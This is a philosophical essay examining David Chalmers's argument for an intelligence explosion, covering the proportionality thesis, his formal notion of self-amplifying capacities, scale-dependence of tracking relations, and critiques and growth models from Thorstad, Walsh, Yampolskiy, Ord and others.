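# The correlation obstacle and self-amplifying capacities in Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

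## Chalmers's argument and the two correlations it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of AI systems creates a more intelligent one. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned the idea into an argument with numbered premises. The argument depends on different abilities rising together, which they might not do. A system could get better at mathematics or law without getting better at building AI systems, and then the chain of successors would stop. Or systems could keep getting better at building systems like themselves without gaining anything that people care about, such as the ability to do science or to make peace. That kind of explosion would give people little reason for worry or hope. Chalmers uses the word "correlate" for both problems, which makes them easy to confuse, but he raises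 them at different points and they affect different parts of the argument.

### Good's reasoning

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected people to build one ultraintelligent machine, after which such machines would design all the later ones. In the passage Chalmers quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

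Good leaves the repetition implicit, but Ord (2026) describes it explicitly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. One AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual activities, including AI research and development. Ord adds that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having a system do more and more of the work of building its successor.

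Good defines his machine as better than people at every intellectual activity, so it is better at design by definition, though one can still ask whether the machines it designs will be better in the same all-round sense. Chalmers instead assumes, for simplicity, a measure that gives every system a single value for intelligence. A system might score higher on such a measure without being better at each activity that goes into it, so Chalmers needs a separate claim linking greater intelligence to better design.

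### The three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. *AI* is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A system that merely runs faster does not count as more intelligent. The argument then has three premises:

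1. The equivalence premise: AI will exist before long.
2. The extension premise: if AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after.
3. The amplification premise: if AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which Chalmers regards as cautious.

Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest could each be a defeater. Chalmers deliberately keeps the term narrow, because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if anything that prevents an explosion counted as one. A system that cannot design a better successor has no such capacity to exercise, so no defeater is stopping it. Chalmers admits that some cases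 are unclear (a shortage of resources could count as a defeater or as a lack of capacity), but in general a doubt about whether smarter systems are better designers is a doubt about the premises that the condition does not answer.

For the equivalence premise, Chalmers argues that people will be able to emulate the brain on other hardware, and that if blind evolution could produce human-level intelligence, people should be able to as well. For the extension premise, he argues that human-level AI will probably come from an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is one of his examples. It is enough for people to do the improving at this step, so only the amplification premise depends on how good the AI systems themselves are at design.

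### The induction behind the amplification premise

Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, human or artificial. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them, and call one system *significantly* more intelligent than another if the gap is at least δ. Each later system in the series, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. Chalmers then reasons as follows:

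- If there is AI+, there is an AI₁. This is true by definition.
- For every n above 0, if AIₙ exists then, absent defeaters, there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
- If the series goes on for every n, there will be AI++.

The argument depends almost entirely on its middle step, and in particular on the substantive claim that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, then AIₙ can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AIₙ₋₁ can create.

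AI₀ created AI₁, so the best system AI₀ can create is at least as intelligent as AI₁. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ. By the claim, AI₁ can therefore create a system, AI₂, that is at least δ more intelligent than the best system AI₀ can create, and so at least δ more intelligent than AI₁. The same reasoning applied to AI₁ and AI₂ gives AI₃, and so on. After n generations, the total gain over AI₀ is at least n times δ.

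Chalmers treats δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times, to answer the objection that no number of small increases would add up to the distance between a mouse and a human. If people are AI₀ and each generation is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the 49th generation passes that mark. Equal steps on one scale become shrinking steps on the logarithm of that scale, so an argument that works for one measure of intelligence will fail for another. Chalmers therefore limits the argument to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence reasonably well.

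The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the argument is unsound because a series of increases that get exponentially smaller will reach a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers correctly pointed out that the definitions exclude such a series, since every step is at least δ. But McDermott can still deny the substantive claim in the middle step, that each system will have a successor that much better than itself.

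### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's *proportionality thesis* is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In the 2012 reply he states it without a separate scale for design capacity: among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

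The words "of a certain class" make the thesis easier to defend, and the 2010 paper already allows for them. The thesis only has to hold for some type of AI system, not for every possible mind. Members of that type must always be able to build a better system of the same type, and people must be able to build the first AI+ of that type. The thesis also only has to hold until the systems reach superintelligence. If a hundred gains of δ are enough for that, the thesis can fail after the hundredth.

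Readers on both sides agree that the case for amplification depends on the thesis. Awret (2012) wrote in the *Introduction* to a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper that the amplification premise "relies crucially" on it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) directs his criticism at it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Chalmers thought in 2012 that the success of his arguments might depend largely on the thesis and on the structure of "intelligence space", the range of possible intelligent systems. He was mildly disappointed that none of the symposium's commentators had focused on either.

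He names three ways in which the thesis might fail:

- *Upper limits.* There may be a ceiling on how intelligent a system can be.
- *Diminishing returns.* A 10% increase in intelligence might yield only 5% at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. A series that keeps halving like this never gets more than about 21% above its starting point.
- *Poor correlation with design capacity.* More intelligent systems need not be better designers.

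The last of these is the design-capacity worry, that smarter systems may be no better at designing intelligent machines, even if much greater intelligence is possible. This differs from diminishing returns, where smarter systems are still better designers, but by a smaller margin each time. Thorstad remarks that many people in Alan Turing's day were more intelligent than he was but had far less talent for designing intelligent machines.

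*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives a version of the same objection, called the "meta-intelligence" argument. The argument is that being intelligent at a task is different from being able to improve one's intelligence at it. A system that learns to understand text or to prove mathematical identities need not be able to improve the learning algorithm that taught it. The paper directs this at Chalmers's remark that if machine learning produces AI, "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm". But that remark belongs to the extension premise, and the "we" in it refers to people. The paper also says that learning algorithms often stop improving at a task however much anyone tunes them, which does bear on the extension premise. The point about a system improving its own algorithm works better as an objection to the amplification premise.

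### The correlation obstacle

Later in the 2010 paper, Chalmers drops the assumption that intelligence is a single thing. His argument instead uses any *self-amplifying capacity*, meaning a capacity whose increases go along with at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems that have it. An explosion that matters then requires such a capacity, a link between it and other capacities of interest, and systems that use the capacities they have. The possible obstacles Chalmers describes correspond to these requirements. There is a *structural obstacle* if no interesting capacity is self-amplifying, and a *manifestation obstacle* if defeaters keep systems from exercising their capacities.

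The *correlation obstacle* arises if a capacity amplifies itself but few or none of the capacities people care about improve with it. Chalmers's example is programming. Each generation of systems might write better programs than the last, and so build still better programmers, without improving at scientific problems, social problems, warfare or peacemaking.

The correlation obstacle is very different from the design-capacity worry. If intelligence does not bring design capacity, the process never starts, or it stalls. Under a correlation obstacle, the process runs at full speed but produces something of little interest. Evidence about one problem may not bear on the other. An AI system that reliably built better AI builders would go far towards answering the design-capacity worry, but we would not yet know whether its descendants could cure a disease or settle a war.

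Recent economic modelling includes a case with the same structure. Ord describes models in which the growing quantity is computational efficiency, the amount of AI labour that a given stock of computing power provides. More efficient systems supply more labour for research, which makes them more efficient still. Ord calls this an *efficiency explosion* and says that an intelligence explosion still has to be modelled. He thinks the efficiency models may give a lower bound, because AI systems could at any point also start researching their own intelligence. But a model in which efficiency amplifies itself does not show whether intelligence would rise with it.

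The two problems blur partly because "intelligence" in Good's version names both the thing that grows and the thing people want more of. Summaries of Chalmers can leave one of the problems out. *The Singularity: Overview and Framework* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, says that he needs only some self-amplifying capacity that correlates with other capacities of interest. This is accurate but incomplete. It leaves the design-capacity worry implicit in the word "self-amplifying", so a reader who met the argument there would think that it depended on only one correlation.

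### A loose end in the paper

In section 2 of the paper, Chalmers lists three ways the proportionality thesis might fail and promises to return to them in section 4 under "structural obstacles". Section 4 does list three structural obstacles, but only two of them, limits in intelligence space and diminishing returns, come from the earlier list. It omits the design-capacity worry and instead includes "failure of takeoff", the possibility that humans are not intelligent enough to create systems more intelligent than themselves.

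The missing worry, that intelligence may not bring design capacity, does not fit under failure of takeoff, which concerns only the human starting point. People might succeed in building an AI+ that then turned out to be a poor designer. Diminishing returns comes closer, because Chalmers allows there that the gains might fall to nothing after a certain point, as they would if smarter systems were no better at design. But his reply appeals to differences in design capacity. A relatively small difference, such as the one between Turing and an average person, seems to lead to a large difference in what gets designed. Someone can accept this and still doubt that intelligence brings design capacity. Thorstad makes much the same complaint when he says that the argument equivocates between intelligence and design capacities.

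Chalmers does not take up the worry in his passage on correlation obstacles either, but his wording there suggests how he would deal with it. He speaks of "self-amplifying capacities such as design capacities", so by this stage design capacity is itself a candidate for the thing that grows. On this approach, one looks for a capacity that by definition includes the ability to create systems with more of it, rather than starting from intelligence and hoping that design capacity comes with it. If intelligence turns out to predict design ability poorly, then it was the wrong capacity to pick, and another may do. This is a reconstruction, since Chalmers never explicitly offers it as his answer to the design-capacity worry. He would no longer have to show that intelligence correlates with design ability, but he would have to show that at least one capacity really amplifies itself.

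## Self-amplifying capacities: Chalmers's reply and its formal version

Anyone who says that one machine is 10% more intelligent than another assumes that intelligence is a single thing and that machines have measurable amounts of it. Chalmers makes both assumptions at first, but in the third section of *The Singularity* he shows how to do without them. Many researchers believe in a general intelligence, often labelled g, that correlates with many mental abilities in people. Chalmers mentions several doubts about relying on it. There may be many ways to rate a thinker, none of which deserves the name "intelligence" more than the others. A notion that works for people may not extend to machines. Even if it does, abilities that correlate in people may not do so in machines.

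### Three assumptions in place of intelligence

The restated argument is about *cognitive capacities*, specific abilities on which one can compare systems. Chalmers assumes that:

1. there is a self-amplifying capacity, G;
2. people can create systems with more G than people have;
3. there is a capacity H that people care about, and large enough increases in G can always produce certain small increases in H.

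It follows that, absent defeaters, G will explode and H will explode with it. In the original argument, intelligence played both roles. In Chalmers's example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. People can plausibly write a system that programs better than they do, and that system could write one that programs better still. If systems that program better also reason better, reasoning ability will rise along the chain, whether or not any of these systems counts as intelligent.

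The AI researcher Marcus Hutter took part in the symposium on Chalmers's paper and mostly agreed with this analysis. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) says that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a definition of intelligence. But Hutter's summary begins by claiming that there is something like intelligence and concludes that intelligence might explode. The restated argument starts from G, whatever G is, and derives the rise of H from the rise of G, so it needs neither that claim nor that conclusion.

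Separating the two roles also helps in judging some of Chalmers's later replies. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that such a measure will at least capture something people care about. That makes what it measures a good candidate for H, but gives no reason to think it amplifies itself. Susan Greenfield feared that AI would lack understanding. Chalmers replied that one can equate intelligence with understanding, since systems with greater understanding will be able to create systems with even greater understanding. He can make that substitution, but each new candidate for G needs separate evidence that it amplifies itself.

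### The definitions

A *parameter* is a function that gives every cognitive system a positive real number, its score. A parameter G *measures* a capacity if G(a) > G(b) exactly when system a has more of the capacity than system b. Chalmers adds in brackets that one might also require the sizes of the scores to correspond to degrees of the capacity, and we will see that he needs this requirement.

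G′(a) is the highest G score among the systems that a can create. If a is a programmer who scores 100 and can build systems that score up to 110, then G(a) = 100 and G′(a) = 110. "Create" has to mean "create directly", because if people got credit for everything their machines go on to build, a machine could never have a higher G′ than the people who built it. Chalmers says in a footnote about evolution that he has a fairly direct mechanism in mind.

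He then defines two relations between parameters, each of which can hold within a limited class of systems:

- G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). A system with 10% more G has at least 10% more H.
- G *loosely tracks* H if, for every level y, there is a level x such that every system with G(a) > x has H(a) > y. There must also be systems above x, since otherwise the condition would hold trivially.

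A system is *downstream* from x if a chain of creations leads from x to it, with G rising at every link. Chalmers calls G a *self-amplifying parameter* relative to x if G′(x) is greater than G(x) and G strictly tracks G′ among the systems downstream from x. In other words, x can build something better than itself, and better systems are at least proportionately better builders. The second condition is the proportionality thesis with G in place of intelligence.

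Call G′(a)/G(a) the *improvement factor* of a. It is how many times better than itself a system can make its successor. Rearranging the inequality for strict tracking shows that this factor must never fall as G rises. So G amplifies itself if the improvement factor starts above 1 and never falls. Chalmers notes that a system far below the human level could begin such a chain, although people are the clearest case.

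### The derivation

The formal argument has two premises. The first is that G is a self-amplifying parameter relative to us. The second is that G loosely tracks H in systems downstream from us. The derivation then runs as follows:

1. Let AI₀ be us. Since G′(AI₀) > G(AI₀), people can create a system AI₁ with G(AI₁) > G(AI₀).
2. Let δ = G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1.
3. Since G strictly tracks G′, G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀).
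4. People created AI₁, so G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). Therefore G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G(AI₁), and AI₁ can create a system AI₂ with G(AI₂) ≥ δ × G(AI₁).
5. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀). Since δ is greater than 1, this passes every level.
6. Absent defeaters, the systems do what they are able to do, so systems with arbitrarily high G will exist.
7. By the second premise, a high enough G guarantees any given level of H, so H will become arbitrarily high too.

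Chalmers leaves the first sentence of step 4 unstated. Step 3 compares AI₁ with people, so strict tracking has to hold between humans and the first machine, and not only among machines. But people build AI systems in large groups, with tools that others made before them. A machine that programs better than any single person could still be worse at building AI than the industry that made it. To avoid this problem, G(AI₀) has to be the score of the whole group that does the building, which is harder for AI₁ to exceed than one person's score.

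Suppose that people score 100 and that every system can build one that is 10% better, so that G′ = 1.1 × G. The levels are then 100, 110, 121, 133.1 and so on. AI₁ has 1.1 times as much G as people, and the best system it can build is 1.1 times as good as the best that people can build (121 against 110), so strict tracking holds exactly. The 48th generation scores about 9,702 and the 49th about 10,672, so a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations.

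Suppose instead that the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. G then rises from 100 to 110, 115.5 and 118.4, and levels off at about 121.4. AI₁ again has 1.1 times as much G as people, but the best system it can build is only 1.05 times as good as the best that people can build, so strict tracking fails at the first comparison.

Strict tracking can also fail when there is no ceiling. The table adds two such cases:

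| Gain at each generation | First levels | Strict tracking | Generations needed for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% each time | 100, 110, 121, 133.1 | holds | 49 |
| 10 points each time | 100, 110, 120, 130 | fails | 990 |
| 10 points, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on | 100, 110, 115, 118.3 | fails | more than 10⁴²⁹ |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on | 100, 110, 115.5, 118.4 | fails | never happens |

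Ord uses gains like those in the third row to show that growth can be boundless even though each gain is smaller than the last. After three generations, that series is slightly behind the one in the fourth row, which has a ceiling. Ord warns that nobody can tell from returns over a finite period whether growth will explode, and these two series are a small example of the difficulty. But boundless growth alone would not be enough for Chalmers, who expects superintelligence within decades of AI+. Strict tracking keeps the number of generations needed to reach it small.

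### Weaker assumptions

Chalmers lists several ways to weaken the argument's assumptions. As with the proportionality thesis, the tracking relations need only hold within some type of system, φ. G′ must then mean the ability to create φ-systems. Perhaps better programmers are proportionately better builders only among systems with a certain architecture. If one of these systems gave its successor a different architecture, the argument would no longer apply to the systems that followed.

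G also needs to amplify itself for only a limited number of generations. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase in G, then log_δ 100 generations are enough. Chalmers supposes that a hundredfold increase in H might require a thousandfold increase in G, which takes log_δ 1000 generations. If G grows by 10% per generation, that is 73 generations instead of 49.

G may also loosely track H′, the capacity to create systems with H, instead of H itself. A system that lacks H could then still create others that have it.

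Finally, G and H can amplify themselves jointly, so that high values of both lead to significantly higher values of each. Suppose that building a better system takes both programming and mathematical ability, and that the best system anyone can build scores 1.1 × √(G × H) on each. If both start at 100, both rise by 10% per generation without end. But if H stays at 100, G rises to 110, 115.4 and 118.2 and never passes 121, and the same limit applies to H if G stays at 100. This version also narrows the gap between the capacity that grows and the one people care about, since H helps drive the growth.

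### The choice of scale

Strict tracking compares ratios of scores, so it depends on how the scores are assigned. If each score in the series with steady 10% gains is replaced by its base-10 logarithm, the systems and what they can build stay the same, but the first three levels become 2.000, 2.041 and 2.083. AI₁ now scores 1.0207 times as high as people, but the best system it can build scores only 1.0203 times as high as the best that people can build, so strict tracking fails. Growth still never stops, because each generation adds the same 0.041, but the total is larger each time, so the improvement factor slowly falls towards 1. The hundredfold rise that took 49 generations is now roughly a doubling, from 2 to 4, and a hundredfold rise on the new scale would take 4,784 generations.

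This bears out Chalmers's earlier remark that an argument that works for one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail for some rescaled one.

The reverse is also true, and it is a bigger problem for Chalmers. If we relabel the levels of the series that levels off at 121.4 as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the new scores are positive numbers in the right order, so by the basic definition they measure the same capacity. Every system now scores twice as high as its creator, and strict tracking holds. After seven generations the score has risen more than a hundredfold, although on the old scale the newest system is only 21% better than people. The first premise is true of the new parameter, but there has been no explosion in any ordinary sense.

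Chalmers therefore needs the sizes of the scores to correspond to degrees of the capacity. His earlier appeal to ordinary judgements may not be enough for this. Most people could say which of two systems is the better programmer, but few could say whether it is 10% or 50% better.

Thorstad raises a similar difficulty. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and he asks what notion of intelligence could make sense of that. But part of his evidence also depends on the choice of scale. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. As Ord explains, these Elo ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds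 that one beats the other. The same progress is exponential when measured by strength, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

Loose tracking is much less sensitive to such choices. If a score grows without bound, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" when unbounded growth in either implies unbounded growth in the other, and replacing a measure with a similar one does not affect whether loose tracking holds. The relabelled scores are not similar to the originals, because the originals stay below 121.4 however high the new ones go. If the original score is the H that people care about, the relabelled G does not loosely track it, so the second premise rules out the relabelling that the first premise allowed.

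A different doubt is whether intelligence should be measured with real numbers at all. If it is, and each agent in a series is more intelligent than the last by at least 1, the series must eventually overtake every other agent. This follows from a property of the real numbers, and Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, sees no reason why it should hold for intelligence, even if each agent is significantly more intelligent than the last. He imagines a master agent that designs better and better sub-agents forever but deliberately keeps each one less intelligent than itself.

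Alexander's own measure uses ordinals, which include infinite numbers. The first of these, ω, is greater than every finite number, so a series of agents scoring 1, 2, 3 and so on would never reach the level of an agent at ω. His agents are highly idealised: they have unlimited time, and their only task is to list theorems. The example doesn't undermine Chalmers's finite version, which needs only a fixed multiple of the human score, but it shows that a capacity need not pass every degree even if G passes every number.

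### Tracking and statistical correlation

Chalmers often says that G must "correlate" with H, and by this he means loose tracking. Loose tracking is about every system above some level of G, including systems that nobody has built. It differs from the statistical correlations that psychologists find between people's test scores, which describe how two scores vary together in a group of existing systems and allow for exceptions.

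Two scores can therefore correlate strongly without loose tracking. Suppose that H = 100 × G/(G + 100) and that humans have a G of 100, which gives them an H of 50. H rises whenever G does, and among systems spread evenly between a G of 100 and a G of 200, the correlation is above 0.99. Yet H never reaches 100, so no increase in G can double the human level of H.

Ord describes two real measures that behave like this: the mean time between a system's failures and the percentage of tasks it gets right. As the first goes to infinity, the second approaches 100%. This ceiling is not disappointing, because a system that is always right has nothing left to gain, but a ceiling on scientific ability just above the human level would be.

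The opposite can also happen. Suppose that H stays at 50 until G reaches 1,000 and equals G/20 from then on. Someone who tested systems with G between 100 and 1,000 would find no relation between the two, even though G loosely tracks H. Evidence from today's systems can make loose tracking more or less plausible only when combined with some view of why the two capacities are connected.

The same examples show that Chalmers's informal wording is weaker than his formal definition. Informally, he assumes only that large enough increases in G can always produce certain small increases in H. When H = 100 × G/(G + 100), increasing G always increases H, but the increases shrink and H stays below 100. The informal assumption supports his conclusion only if the small increases have a fixed minimum size. The formal definition avoids this problem because it covers every level of H. The finite version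 of the argument requires only that H can reach the level that counts as far beyond human.

### What becomes of the design-capacity worry

The design-capacity worry in its original form cannot arise for G, since a capacity counts as self-amplifying only if it brings the ability to create more of itself. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but worse at designing machines, which is a problem for the claim about intelligence but not for a claim about G, since those people may have had less G. This helps Chalmers, because a critic now has to doubt that any suitable capacity amplifies itself, which is a stronger position than doubting that intelligence does.

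But defining a self-amplifying capacity does not show that one exists. *The Singularity: A Reply* discusses a parallel to Good's argument suggested by a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of these activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts that we can teach a superteacher and that a teacher who is 10% better can make pupils 10% better at teaching. These doubts match the two parts of his definition, that G′(x) > G(x) and that G strictly tracks G′. Teaching includes teaching teachers, just as programming includes writing programs that program, but this doesn't guarantee that either capacity is self-amplifying.

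Alexander proves that if one agent knows a program listing everything a second agent knows, and also knows that the second agent is truthful, then the first agent is more intelligent by his ordinal measure. A builder that knows this much about its creation therefore cannot make it more intelligent than itself by that measure. The result does not apply to builders who lack such knowledge, and people who train a model by machine learning rarely know that everything it asserts is true.

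Walsh's "meta-intelligence" objection, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, is that being intelligent at a task is different from being able to improve one's intelligence at it. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, responds by citing Chalmers's induction, and adds that the induction assumes the proportionality thesis. But Walsh's objection gives a reason to doubt that thesis, so the induction assumes the point at issue and cannot answer the objection. Restating the thesis in terms of G would not answer it either.

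Thorstad grants that Chalmers may replace "intelligence" with another term and asks whether comparing Turing with an average person still supports the argument. If G is design capacity, the example has to show that a small difference in the designers' capacity led to a large difference in their machines' design capacity. Thorstad answers that it is not obvious that Turing's machines had any design capacity. Nor is it obvious that Turing's advantage over an average person was small, since what he designed is evidence that it was large.

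## Does any capacity amplify itself?

Chalmers gives two sentences of evidence for the proportionality thesis, and Thorstad quotes both. In the first, Chalmers expects a 10% increase in intelligence-related capacities to lead to breakthroughs, and so to an increase of well over 10% in the next generation. In the second, he gives the example of Turing, where a relatively small advantage in design capacity seems to have made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

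Thorstad thinks the remark about breakthroughs restates the thesis, so only the Turing example supports it. He objects that the example shifts from intelligence to design capacity, and that using design capacity in both places does not fix the problem. He also objects that the example describes a single moment. Sceptics can accept that the thesis held at some point in the history of computing, but they deny that it will keep holding through a long series of improvements. Turing's time was also unusually favourable, because the easy discoveries were still available.

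This objection is strong. A hundredfold rise at 10% per generation takes 49 generations, and the example of Turing and the average person covers at most the first. Strict tracking requires that a system with 10% more of a capacity can build systems with at least 10% more of it. This has to hold between people and the first machine, and then between each machine and the next. Turing and the average person are both human, so comparing them is only an analogy, even for the first step.

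### Falling research productivity

Thorstad also gives reasons to expect improvement to slow down. He argues that researchers in most fields make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. The US Food and Drug Administration approved over forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry did far more research to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. He thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because the remaining problems get harder no matter who works on them.

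But a capacity could still amplify itself while research productivity falls, because in an explosion the researchers improve too. In those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose about eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. So each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the number of transistors. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the research effort going into chips, progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find.

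Better chips helped engineers design chips, but doubling the number of transistors did not double the amount of research. Whether a capacity amplifies itself depends on how much each improvement adds to research ability, and Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is better on this point. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the last tenth does not speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. AI research could have a slow step of this kind, such as the training runs that test new ideas.

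### A growth condition for AI research

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) defend the idea of an intelligence explosion against recent philosophical critics. They distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to support but nearly as worrying for AI safety. For the strong version, they offer evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions for strong growth.

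In an interview for Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad discussed a "weak singularity hypothesis" without naming its authors. He described it as the view that AI keeps improving, but that the improvement need not accelerate or take AI orders of magnitude beyond people. He calls this an entirely different claim. It is too weak for Chalmers, who needs superintelligence, but Thorstad's usual target is stronger than Chalmers needs. Thorstad writes in his paper that most authors have in mind hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a finite date. Strict tracking requires only that the percentage gain never falls from one generation to the next. Thorstad calculates that intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, which is fast enough for Chalmers, who allows decades.

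The model in *Rebooting the Singularity* comes from a family that economists use for the growth of ideas. Ord sets out the central equation:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ is at most 1, because researchers working on a problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is greater than 0, because ideas get harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research labour, so L rises in proportion to A. A then grows at a rate proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), which is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the condition as the algorithms at least doubling in quality when research effort doubles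 and the number of chips stays the same.

This is very close to strict tracking. Suppose each system spends the same amount of time building its successor, and the first one raises efficiency from 100 to 110. If λ equals β, the next system raises it by another 10%, to 121, and strict tracking holds exactly. If λ is 0.5 less than β, the next system raises it by only 9.5%, to 120.5, and strict tracking fails. If λ is 0.5 more than β, efficiency reaches 121.5, and the percentage gains grow from then on. So under these assumptions, efficiency amplifies itself in Chalmers's sense if λ is at least as large as β.

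Unlike the Turing example, this condition contains numbers researchers can try to estimate. According to 80,000 Hours, studies of past algorithmic research suggest that the returns could be too low but have a good chance of being high enough. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use one estimate with a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42, and any value above 1 would satisfy the condition. Such estimates are much better evidence than one anecdote, but they come from human research over a limited period, so Thorstad's objection to generalising from the early part of a curve still applies.

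The model also assumes that copies of an AI system add up like extra researchers. A reader of Kirk-Giannini's post about *Rebooting the Singularity* objected that two copies of a system are not like two people, who bring different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of Ava, an imagined talented researcher at a top lab, would start with the same ideas but could retrain and think of new ones, whereas a lab that kept hiring would have to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The reader answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of her blind spots. The disagreement greatly affects the result, because if doubling the number of copies gave only about 1.4 times as much useful labour, the returns would have to exceed 2 instead of 1, and most of the interval from 0.82 to 2.42 would be too low.

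The model avoids the objection about design capacity but does not answer it. It starts with AI systems that already do machine learning research as well as people, and the amount of research they can do on the same chips then grows. There is no need to infer design capacity from intelligence, but the model also gives no reason to think that a more intelligent system would be a better designer. It does not apply until AI can do the whole job. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes this as handling the entire cycle, from formulating research questions to testing and refining new AI.

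A capacity that does not amplify itself alone might do so together with others. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one research sector makes other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. They find that these two feedback loops can offset diminishing returns to ideas. This resembles Chalmers's suggestion that two capacities might amplify themselves jointly. But some of the growth in their model comes from higher research spending, which is not an ability of the AI systems.

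### Doing a task and improving at it

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh doubts that ability at ordinary tasks leads to the ability to improve AI, and he supports the distinction with examples from machines and people. By 2016 deep learning had become much better at recognising speech and objects, but this had not improved deep learning itself, and people had worked hard for every advance in the algorithms. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a similar distinction to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defined recursive self-improvement as expanding a system's capacity to improve and not just its performance on tasks.

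The example from deep learning is now out of date. Ord lists cases in which AI found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. But Walsh's distinction still holds, because a faster way to multiply matrices makes the next system cheaper to train without necessarily making it better at finding further improvements of this kind.

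In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligent system is by definition better than people in every domain, so it would be better at AI research. This inference is valid, but it assumes most of what is in dispute. Chalmers has to show how AI+ leads to superintelligence, whereas Yampolskiy starts with a system that is already superintelligent. If superintelligence includes being better at improving AI, then Walsh can doubt that systems that are good at other tasks will ever become superintelligent.

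Even being better than people at AI research would not be enough for strict tracking. Suppose people score 100 and can build a machine that scores 110, and this machine can build one that scores 111. The machine is better at AI research than people are, since 111 is more than 110. But it improves on itself by less than 1%, while people improved on themselves by 10%. Yampolskiy concedes part of this, saying that a superintelligent system will improve intelligence if that is possible, but that the possibility remains speculative. He calls Walsh's point probably the strongest of the six objections he considers.

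### Chalmers's replies to his commentators

The phrase "self-amplifying" never appears in *The Singularity: A Reply*, where Chalmers could have developed his own answer. In that paper, he still defends the proportionality thesis in terms of intelligence.

McDermott objected that shrinking gains reach a limit, but the definition of δ excludes this case. He also objected that no method of improving AI can be extended forever. Chalmers agrees that a single method is unlikely to lead to superintelligence, but he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding better methods. He calls this "hill-leaping", as opposed to climbing one hill step by step. It would explain why progress need not stop when one method runs out. But anyone who doubts that intelligence brings design capacity will also doubt that more intelligent systems would find better methods.

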